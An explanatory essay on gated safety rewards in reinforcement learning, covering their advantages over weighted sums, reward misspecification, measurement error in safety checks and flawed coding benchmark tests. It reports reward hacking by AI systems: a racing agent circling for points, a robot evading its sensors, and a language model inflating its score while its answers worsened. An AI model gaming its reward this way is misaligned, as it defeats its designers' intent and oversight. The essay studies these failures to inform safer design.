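# Rewards that drop to zero when a condition fails: why they do not guarantee safe behaviour

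## What a gated reward is and what it takes for granted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a formula scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Engineers train robots, driving software and the language models behind chatbots this way. A gated reward is one way to include safety in the formula. It multiplies the task score by a check on some condition, such as "no collision" or "no policy violation", so an outcome that fails the check scores zero however well the task went. Whether this guarantees safe behaviour depends on several things that the formula does not contain.

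Suppose a grocery chain wants robots to deliver orders along city pavements. The reward function is the rule that scores each trip, perhaps by the share of orders that arrive on time. The robot's policy is how it chooses its speed and path from what its cameras show, and training adjusts this policy. Luck affects how any single trip goes, so training aims for a high expected reward, which is the average reward over all the ways a trip could go, weighted by probability. A policy that scores 1 on nine trips in ten and 0 on the tenth has an expected reward of 0.9.

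The chain wants orders to arrive on time, but it also wants nobody hurt, no pram forced into the road and no flower bed flattened. Together these are the intended value, whether or not any formula includes them all. The on-time share is a measurable proxy for that value. A robot that cuts across the flower bed arrives sooner, and if training makes such short cuts more common, the measured reward goes up while the intended result gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

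The same gap appears in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of language models that give medical advice. Its proxy is "coverage", the score an answer earns on a checklist of criteria. The authors want "appropriateness", meaning that the answer gets the decision right for this user and states any emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. They score appropriateness on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that training never used. This second score is also a proxy, because a language model applies the criteria.

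### Multiplying instead of adding

The gated reward has the form

R = G × T

where T is the task score and G, the gate, is a factor between 0 and 1. In the simplest version G is 1 when the check finds the condition satisfied and 0 when it does not. The condition itself, that the robot struck nobody, is a fact about the street. What enters the formula is a signal: a bump sensor's reading, a test result, a judge's verdict.

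The usual alternative is an additive reward, a weighted sum of the two scores:

R = w<sub>T</sub> × T + w<sub>G</sub> × G

Take weights of 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for safety, and score three trips by the grocery robot both ways.

| Trip | T | G | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast, strikes a pedestrian | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Drives carefully, delivers some orders late | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
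| Never leaves the depot | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the trip with the collision first, because its extra 0.4 of task score adds 0.32 after weighting, while the safety failure subtracts only 0.20. The gated reward ranks the careful trip first and gives the trip with the collision zero.

A gated reward also gives the collision and the idle robot the same score. Any formula that combines several scores into one number will give some different outcomes the same result. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem with weighted sums, where two answers with quite different strengths can receive the same total and training then treats them alike. Multiplying the scores instead produces different ties, because every failed outcome gets the same bottom score as every useless one.

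A heavier weight on safety would also have fixed the ranking in the table. If the two weights add up to one, the careful trip scores higher than the collision once w<sub>G</sub> passes about 0.29. If the best safe trip had a task score of only 0.3, the weight would have to pass 0.41. The weight needed therefore depends on how much the system gives up by being safe, which the designer may not know in advance. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in control problems, some finite penalty for failure always makes the best-scoring behaviour safe as well, and that a larger penalty does no harm to the best achievable result. However, the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. These results qualify the contrast between the two formulas, because a sum with a large enough penalty can do what the product does, although the product has the advantage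 that nobody has to find that penalty.

### Three designs in use

OpenAI used a product of this kind in the safety training of GPT-5, a language model it released in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models, which are programs trained to grade answers. One gives a helpfulness score h and the other a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. An answer that severely violates the content policy gets s = 0, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. OpenAI reports that the resulting models were both safer and more helpful than ones it had trained to refuse.

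The driving benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) multiplies a weighted average of progress, safety margin and comfort by several penalty factors. One of these, "no at-fault collision", reduces the score for a scene to 0 if the software is at fault for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. The formula is still in use, and *ReactDrive* (2026) reports its results with it.

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, apply the gate to each action instead of to a finished outcome. The name stands for Safety Critic Policy Optimization, and the method replaces the ordinary reward r with

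r′(s, a) = r(s, a) × Q<sup>c</sup>(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and Q<sup>c</sup>(s, a) is the estimated probability that a run taking this action stays within its safety limit to the end. An action earns nothing if it always leads to a violation and keeps its full reward if it never does. Mhamed and Gu call it counterproductive to count reward obtained by acting unsafely.

Some of these gates are stricter than others. In *NAVSIM*, a collision with a road user reduces the reward to zero, while OpenAI's safety score can give borderline answers a value between 0 and 1. An answer with s = 0.8 and h = 1 earns 0.8, which beats a fully compliant answer with h = 0.7. Extra helpfulness can therefore make up for a mild violation, and it stops adding to the reward only when s = 0. SCPO's factor is also graded, but by the probability of a violation rather than its severity.

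Gated rewards all require a task score T that never goes below zero. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), on a robot that walks and handles objects, explains why. The multiplier shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so any penalty in T shrinks when the robot breaks the constraint. If the task score is −5, a closed gate multiplies it by 0, so breaking the constraint raises the reward from −5 to 0. Mhamed and Gu avoid this by adding a constant to the reward wherever it would otherwise be negative.

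OpenAI had earlier used a sum for much the same purpose. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) adds a weighted sum of features, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language", to a helpfulness score. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the GPT-5 method, describes these rules as the company's way of trading off helpfulness and safety for GPT-4. OpenAI says there that it adopted the newer training because models that had learned to refuse outright were judging how innocent a request sounded, and would answer a dangerous question if the wording was mild enough. That reason has little to do with whether scores are added or multiplied.

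### The case for the gate

The best argument for multiplying is that a weighted sum lets a system make up for a safety failure with points earned elsewhere, because each criterion counts at a fixed rate regardless of the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how little effort this can take. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn as much as a reminder to stay hydrated, although the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes almost none. Before training anything on the reward, the authors tested for this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. An answer that drops the key decision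 and mentions one more item therefore scores higher.

A product has no such exchange rate. In the weighted sum, a small improvement in T always adds w<sub>T</sub> times that improvement. In the gated reward, it adds G times the improvement, which is zero while the gate is closed. The grocery robot that has struck someone gets no reward for having been quick. Opening a closed gate also adds exactly T to the reward, so the better a system is at its task, the more reward it loses by a violation. With fixed weights, the loss from a violation stays the same as the system becomes more capable, while the gains from cutting corners may grow.

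Dent (2026) makes the moral version of the argument in *HealthCraft*, a simulated emergency department for testing and training AI models. Dent writes that emergency medicine tolerates "no tradeoff between a lethal error and an otherwise competent performance". The reward is the share of criteria that a model meets, but it drops to zero if the model fails any criterion that Dent has marked as safety-critical. A typical safety-critical criterion forbids ordering a blood thinner when the patient may have a torn aorta. Models in Dent's tests routinely met 10 of 11 criteria and scored 0 because the one they failed was safety-critical. A plain average would have given them 0.91. Dent also sorts the criteria into weighted categories to analyse errors, but keeps those weights out of the reward, arguing that they would reintroduce the tradeoff.

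Other designers have arrived at the same structure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models at Huawei to answer questions about images. They object that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", so they multiply their weighted sum by two factors. One drops to 0 when an answer fails an essential criterion, and the other when it breaks a rule of form, for instance by repeating itself. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) applies the idea over time. Once a system has broken a safety rule, its reward stays at a fixed value, typically zero or a negative constant, for the rest of the run. A self-driving car that has run a red light, for example, cannot make up for it by driving well afterwards.

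Direct comparisons favour the gate, though they are small. *FACES* (2026), on chatbots for emotional support, ranks the same candidate answers under several formulas and counts the "critical failures" in each formula's top quarter. A critical failure is an answer whose support strategy or final outcome scored in the bottom quarter. The weighted sum let through 11 such answers (2.4 per cent), and the gated formula let through none. Since the gate uses the same two scores that define a failure, a figure near zero was almost certain. Two other formulas that limit how far a high score can offset a low one, including the geometric mean, also let through none, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the sum than for the gate in particular. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that raised its reward by displaying behaviours meant to help it reach a correct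 answer, while its answers got worse. Rewarding those behaviours only when the answer was right stopped this. The guide recommends adding a gate rather than adjusting the weights, but warns that if the gate almost never opens, the model has nothing to learn from.

### Five assumptions

The discussion so far covers only how a formula ranks outcomes. The claim that a gated reward makes a system safe is about how the system will behave, and it follows from the ranking only if five further assumptions are true. Any one of them can be false even when the other four are true.

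1. The condition is the right one. Whatever the designers have written down must cover the harms they care about. "No collision" does not cover the pram that swerves into the road to avoid the robot. Mu and colleagues are open about taking this step for granted: they assume that the people with a stake in the matter have already agreed on the rules, and leave the design of those rules out of scope.

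2. The signal tracks the condition. The gate opens and closes on a measurement, and measurements err in two directions. In a false pass the gate opens although the condition is absent, as when the bump sensor misses a light knock. In a false block it closes although the condition is present.

3. The arithmetic makes violation never worthwhile. The policy with the highest expected reward has to be one that keeps to the condition, even in situations where breaking it would bring a large gain and end in a violation only some of the time.

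4. The signal stays accurate under optimisation. A check can work well on ordinary behaviour and still fail on the behaviour that training finds by pushing against it. Yu and colleagues observe that scoring errors merely add noise when someone grades a fixed set of answers, whereas in training any systematic error becomes an incentive. Dent releases *HealthCraft* as a benchmark for evaluation and warns that its reward is not yet safe to train on.

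5. The trained system behaves in use as the reward led it to behave in training. The reward function acts on the policy only while training lasts, and only in the situations that training includes. A policy can earn full marks there, under a correct reward, and pursue a different goal when it meets something new. The term for this is goal misgeneralisation. The grocery robot may have learned to keep clear of pedestrians, or it may have learned to keep clear of anything upright and moving, and on the streets where it trained the two could have earned the same score.

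## Choosing the condition: what a written rule leaves out

A gate can protect only what its condition covers, so the designer must first write that condition down. Suppose a hospital trains software to decide which patients get which treatment. The task score T is the number of patients treated each week, and the hospital wants a gate that stops the software from harming people to raise T.

### One condition, repaired twice

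The obvious condition is that the week's reward drops to zero if any human dies. Read literally, this makes the reward zero every week, because somebody in the world always dies. If the condition covers only the hospital's own patients, a single death still wipes out the week's reward. Some patients will die whatever the hospital does, so the software earns more by turning dying patients away. It also earns more by refusing a risky operation to someone who will die at home a month later without it. The condition also permits any harm short of death. Software that sends people home half-healed, some of them disabled for life, treats more patients and still gets its reward.

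The hospital might therefore change "dies" to "is injured". Permanent disability would then reduce the reward to zero, but so would most surgery, including Young's (2025) example in *What is Harm?* of amputating a limb to save a life. The software could still leave a disease untreated, ruin a family with the bill, or pass a patient's records to an employer without losing the reward, since none of these injures anyone in the ordinary sense.

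"Is worse off" covers the bill and the records, and it allows the amputation, because the patient would otherwise have died. But the rule must also specify what the patient's outcome is compared with. If the comparison is with the patient's state on arrival, the gate closes whenever an illness progresses despite good care. If the comparison is with no treatment at all, the software can leave every difficult case untreated and still meet the condition. If the comparison is with the best the hospital could have done for that patient, the gate closes whenever patients compete for care. Young describes a choice between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. Whoever has to wait is worse off than under the other choice, so both choices score zero and the software has no reward-based reason to prefer either.

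Even with the comparison settled, someone has to decide what counts as worse. Young's example is chemotherapy that prolongs a patient's life but makes it more miserable. A rule that counts only death as worse is easy to check, but it omits most of what the hospital cares about. Using "worse off" in the rule omits far less, but only because the phrase stands for the whole judgement that the hospital was trying to write down.

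### Why more patches may not close the gap

The general warning predates modern reinforcement learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could sacrifice the country to win on points, if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that when machines act too fast or too irrevocably for people to step in, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If the factory owner checked his stock every week, he could stop production after losing only a week's bottles.

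Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) explains why patching a wish can go on for so long. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about any outcome the user can describe to its sensors. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. When he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck.

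The Outcome Pump even has something like a gate, called the Regret Button. The device makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button, so the outcome passes.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that a person values many things. The user wants his mother alive, but he also wants her unburned and not traumatised, and he would not trade a stranger's life for hers. He might accept the death of the family dog. Yudkowsky grants that some finite description would cover all such judgements, but he denies that it would be short and concludes that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe. The wish sounds safer than it is because a person asked to help would never consider blowing up the building.

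Contracts have a similar gap. A complete contract would specify what each party receives for every action in every circumstance, but people hardly ever write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The wording looks complete, but neither party intends the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Drafters overlook some circumstances, leave out others because working them out in advance would take too much effort, and omit terms that no court could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in reward design, and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

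Contracts between people work anyway, largely because law and custom supply the missing terms. A judge can excuse the pea grower even though the contract never mentions hurricanes. No judge interprets a reward formula, so in a case the designer never imagined, the software gets whatever score the formula produces as written.

### A boat race with no reward for progress

A well-known case of an omitted aim comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In 2016 OpenAI was using it to measure how well its learning systems could race, with the game's own score as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good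 race.

The trained system found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra points along the way that make a task easier to learn, and warns that such points can change which behaviour scores best. Adding a large reward for finishing might not have fixed this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple model in which reaching the final goal earns a large reward M but is followed by a very long wait before the next chance. The system can also stay in an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1 per step. If the reward function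 mistakenly gives M/20 per step there, the best-scoring policy stays in that state permanently, even though reaching the goal still earns the full M.

A gate would have helped the boat only if OpenAI had chosen the right condition. If the condition were "no fire and no collisions", the best policy might be to circle the lagoon more carefully. If it were "finishes the race", the boat would score most by circling for as long as the race allowed and crossing the line at the last moment. OpenAI wanted a fast finish, so the condition would also have needed a time limit.

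### What optimisation does to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an omission of this kind must lead to a bad outcome. The paper describes the world by L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. For a service that recommends content, the attributes might be advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because resources are limited, beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine's reward is a proxy that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

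Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may not even be suboptimal when an omitted attribute reaches its floor. Their second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited loss. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are both physically possible and worth at least u to people must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy of this type drives utility arbitrarily low,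 provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimised without unlimited loss.

The condition often holds when, as any attribute increases, each further increase adds less utility for the resources it uses. In the recommendation example, a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality raises total utility at first, but utility then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

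The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the machine optimises without limit, nobody revises the reward, and every attribute draws on the same limited resources. An omitted attribute that does not compete with the proxy for resources could remain unchanged.

### A gate on one attribute out of three

The theorems assume a proxy that is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes. A gated reward does neither, because it jumps at the threshold and does not increase further as the gated attribute rises above that point. The reasoning behind the first theorem still applies, as a small example shows.

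An agent divides ten units of a resource among x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>, none of which can be negative. The true value of a split is √x<sub>1</sub> + √x<sub>2</sub> + √x<sub>3</sub>, so the first units given to each add the most value. The reward is x<sub>2</sub> if x<sub>1</sub> is at least 2, and zero otherwise. The highest-scoring split is (2, 8, 0). The reward omits x<sub>3</sub>, which gets nothing because each unit there would earn reward if moved to x<sub>2</sub>. For the same reason, x<sub>1</sub> gets only the required 2.

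| Reward | Best-scoring split | True value |
|---|---|---|
| x<sub>2</sub>, with no gate | (0, 10, 0) | 3.16 |
| x<sub>2</sub> if x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 2 | (2, 8, 0) | 4.24 |
| x<sub>2</sub> if x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 5 | (5, 5, 0) | 4.47 |
| x<sub>2</sub> if x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 2 and x<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2 | (2, 6, 2) | 5.28 |
| Equal split, for comparison | (3.33, 3.33, 3.33) | 5.48 |

The gate on x<sub>1</sub> is worth having, since it raises the true value from 3.16 to 4.24. Making it stricter helps only a little, because even the best threshold, 5, raises the value only to 4.47. Adding x<sub>3</sub> to the condition, even at the modest level of 2, raises it to 5.28. A designer who responds to every accident by tightening the existing conditions will therefore gain little if the main problem is something that no condition covers.

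With square roots the loss is limited, because an attribute can't contribute less than zero to the total. If the true value is instead the sum of the natural logarithms, the equal split is worth 3.61, the split (2, 7.99, 0.01) is worth −1.83, and (2, 7.9999, 0.0001) is worth −6.44. Moving from the second of these splits to the third adds less than 0.01 to the reward but lowers the true value by 4.6, and further steps of the same kind lower it without limit. Flower beds are perhaps closer to the square-root case, since losing all of them is a limited loss, while breathable air is closer to the logarithmic case.

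### Conditions about the past

A designer may know exactly what to require and still be unable to express it in the reward. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks such a reward can express. They let the designer state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of events. For each format, they found a task that no Markov reward captures.

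One of the paper's examples has two situations with two possible actions in each, and the designer accepts all but one of the four resulting policies. For the grocery robot, the rule might be that it may use the cycle lane on the way out or on the way back, but not both. For all the acceptable policies to share the top score, using the lane must carry no penalty in either direction. Using it both ways then carries no penalty either, so the forbidden policy also gets the top score. A small penalty for each use would put the forbidden policy last, but training would then favour avoiding the lane altogether, although the designer had no objection to one use.

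Memory solves this problem. If the robot's state includes a flag that records whether it has already used the lane, the reward can drop to zero when the robot uses it again. Even "no collision during this trip" needs a flag if the reward arrives at the end, because the robot's position at the customer's door does not show whether it hit someone ten minutes earlier. But each yes-or-no flag doubles the number of situations in which the system has to learn what to do, so ten flags multiply that number by 1,024. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards rather than rewards that depend on the full history.

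Their result does not show that Markov rewards fail to express most useful conditions. They also provide an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either constructs a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that they give a counterexample for each format rather than a general test, and derives exact conditions for three other classes of task. One is "modal" tasks, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to stop before the kerb".

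### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young makes a much stronger claim, that nobody can ever specify harm completely. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the true classification of outcomes as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the classification is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that

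I(O; I) < H(O)

so that some uncertainty about harm always remains.

The proof sketch assumes its conclusion. Its premise is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks, which rules out a perfect specification from the start. But a committee can decide what counts as harm independently of any document, and a designer can then copy its decision in full. If the committee judges three of ten equally likely outcomes harmful, the uncertainty about whether an outcome is harmful is 0.88 bits, and a specification that lists those three outcomes removes all of it. The theorem therefore fails in a case where harm is external in the ordinary sense.

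Young also suggests testing the claim with data, but the version to test is that I(O; I) is at most H(O). This is true of any two variables, so no data could contradict it.

Young's examples are more persuasive than the theorem. When doctors disagree about triage, for example, no specification can match all their judgements, however long. Young also suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, which would make "no fractures" a better condition for a gate than "no distress". Young acknowledges that others could challenge the assumptions about formal systems on which the proof depends.

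*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a more modest version of the claim, arguing that a foolproof specification could require spelling out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. For example, thirty yes-or-no features can distinguish more than a billion situations. But one short rule, such as "strike nobody", often covers a great many of them, so the count shows only how long a specification might have to be.

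Similar caution applies to proofs about checking a finished system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews results showing that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is computationally intractable in the worst case. It adds that these results do not mean that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify.

### When a partial condition is enough

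Leaving an action out of the condition does damage only if the system can take that action and scores better by taking it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. For example, the grocery robot's condition can leave out gas mains because the robot cannot reach them.

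How hard the system optimises also matters. Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, and his Outcome Pump goes wrong partly because the wish rewards every extra metre of distance. If the wish were for the mother to be outside within twenty minutes, at any distance, an ordinary rescue would fully satisfy it. A device that changed the odds only mildly would probably produce an ordinary rescue, since these are far more common than explosions that throw people clear.

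Suppose the system in the three-attribute example starts from the equal split and receives the full reward as soon as x<sub>2</sub> reaches 4, with x<sub>1</sub> still at least 2. If it takes the extra 0.67 units from x<sub>3</sub> and then stops, the true value falls by 0.02, whereas full optimisation of the original reward lowered it by 1.23. The capped reward is safer because it gives the system no reason to go further, but it does not make the system stop there, since (2, 8, 0) scores exactly as well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that recommend limiting optimisation in this way. However, a condition that is adequate for a weak system may become inadequate once its developer trains a stronger one on the same reward.

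Revising the objective is another remedy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the problem to closed, fixed specifications rather than to specification itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that contract drafters likewise leave some terms open on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. For AI, this means releasing a system before its reward is complete, so the designer has to weigh the harm it might do in the meantime against what they would learn from its use.

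In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine that can waste resources might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision, people can keep rewriting the proxy around the attributes that matter most to them at that moment. Each revision then brings an improvement until those attributes matter no more than the next most important one.

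Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves every omitted attribute as it was. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. But the machine must avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed, which they describe as a difficult problem in its own right. Combining this restraint with regularly revising the reward leads to the best possible state. Each round rewards the attribute whose next unit matters most and the one whose next unit matters least, and holds the rest fixed. From (2, 8, 0), the first round trades x<sub>2</sub> against x<sub>3</sub> and reaches (2, 4, 4), worth 5.41. The second trades x<sub>1</sub> against x<sub>2</sub> and reaches (3, 3, 4), worth 5.46, close to the maximum of 5.48. The method depends on somebody noticing that x<sub>3</sub> has fallen to zero.

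A designer can also keep an ambiguous condition and apply it cautiously. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes blocking an action if a violation is too likely under any plausible reading of the safety specification. In the hospital, this would prevent many harms that a check based on a single reading would miss. It would also block the chemotherapy, which leaves the patient worse off under at least one plausible reading.

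Language models have made vague conditions more usable than they were when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) examines whether GPT-4's apparent ability to follow directions and respect moral limits should make people more optimistic about giving AI systems human values. In a note added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky answers a related criticism by saying he never doubted that an advanced AI could understand human values. His point was about how much such a system would have to care about. Understanding already helps with the narrower job of writing a gate. The hospital could keep the words "worse off" and have a language model apply them case by case, although the gate would then be only as reliable as the model's judgments.

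## Measuring the condition: when the signal and the fact come apart

Suppose the grocery chain has chosen a good condition, that its robot hits nobody, and the gate uses a bump sensor to check this. The sensor's reading can be wrong in several ways, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

Random error is the easiest to deal with. The sensor sometimes fails to register a collision, for reasons unrelated to the robot or the pedestrian. A second sensor helps. If each sensor misses 5 per cent of collisions and their failures are independent, both miss the same collision only 0.25 per cent of the time.

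The sensor may also work perfectly but measure the wrong thing. It responds to pressure on the front bumper, which usually comes with a collision, but a wheel that runs over someone's foot puts no pressure there. Adding more bumper sensors would not help, because they would miss the accident too.

The problem is worse if the robot can change the reading without changing the fact it is meant to measure. A robot with no sensor at the back could learn to reverse through crowds. Its readings would improve while it hit as many people as before.

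### How many violations get through

Suppose a system violates the condition in 2 per cent of its outputs, or 200 out of 10,000. A check that catches 95 per cent of violations blocks 190 of them and passes 10. If the check also passes 99 per cent of good outputs, it passes 9,702 of the 9,800 good ones and blocks 98. In total, 9,712 outputs pass, and 10 of those, about 0.1 per cent, are violations.

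In general, if v is the share of outputs that violate the condition, c the share of violations that the check catches and g the share of good outputs that it passes, then

violations among passed outputs = v(1 − c) / [v(1 − c) + (1 − v)g]

A figure of 0.1 per cent sounds much better than "misses one violation in twenty", though both describe the same check. The figure is so low because 98 per cent of the system's outputs were already good. Over a million training trips, this gate would still reward 1,000 collisions. False blocks are also more common than the 99 per cent figure suggests. Of the 288 outputs that score zero, 98 are good, or about a third.

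The table shows the same calculation for different sets of outputs. In every row, the check passes 99 per cent of good outputs.

| Outputs that violate | Violations caught | Violations among passed outputs | Good outputs among blocked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 0.10% | 34% |
| 20% | 95% | 1.2% | 4% |
| 50% | 95% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.0% | 49% |

In the second and third rows, the check works as well as before, but the system breaks the condition more often. In the last row, violations are as rare as at the start, but half are of a kind the check misses. Either change multiplies the share of violations among passed outputs by at least ten.

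The 0.1 per cent therefore applies only to the mix of outputs on which the designers measured it. They may have sampled trips by an early version of the robot, had people review video of each one, and calculated the rates correctly. But training then changes how the robot behaves and can make the errors that the check misses more common, so the old figure is a poor guide to the trained robot.

### Medical cost as a measure of medical need

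A well-known case of a signal that measures the wrong thing comes from health care. Health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so some systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues analysed a widely used tool that used each patient's predicted future medical costs as a measure of need.

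Sicker people usually cost more, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that unequal access to care made white patients more likely to seek treatment, and to run up costs, than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Black patients were therefore less likely to get a place than white patients with the same level of need. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

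The software could have predicted costs perfectly and still had this fault. Suppose two patients are equally ill, one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $6,000, and the programme admits anyone predicted to cost more than $8,000. Better cost data only makes it more certain that the second patient misses out. Changing the target from spending to a more direct measure of health helped. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

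The tool was not a reward function, but a gate that required low predicted cost would have the same fault if its designers took low predicted cost to mean that the patient was well. The hospital software from the previous section could then satisfy the gate's condition by discharging patients who rarely seek treatment.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much worse a systematic fault is than a random one. The comparison is possible because a program can compute the right score in the setting the paper uses. In that setting, lists of access rules allow or block an AI system's action based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. These features combine into 124,416 possible situations. A language model explains a decision by citing features, and the program works out exactly which features were responsible for it.

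The researchers then degraded the scoring and measured how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half a wrong choice. When they introduced random mistakes about which features an explanation cited, the score chose wrongly 4.3 per cent of the time at an error rate of 5 per cent per feature, and 30.8 per cent of the time at a rate of 30 per cent. A score that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision had no random error, but it chose wrongly 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss.

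Leaving one rule out of the list produced a figure of 4.2 per cent, about the same as light noise. But the shortened list decided 10.1 per cent of all situations wrongly, and it would get the same ones wrong every time. Someone who looked only at how well the score ranked explanations would have thought the two faults were equivalent.

### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Some of the most detailed measurements of false blocks and false passes come from programming, where the signal is usually a set of tests that anyone can rerun. A language model receives a description of a bug and writes a patch (a change to the code). The reward is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds such training tasks from changes programmers have made on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The condition is that the patch fixes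 the bug. The tests are only a signal of that, because the original programmers wrote them to check one particular fix.

The most closely studied set of such tests is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and discarding those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these 138 tasks had material faults.

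In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not share. One task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. In one of these tasks, the programmer who wrote the original patch had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. Another 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

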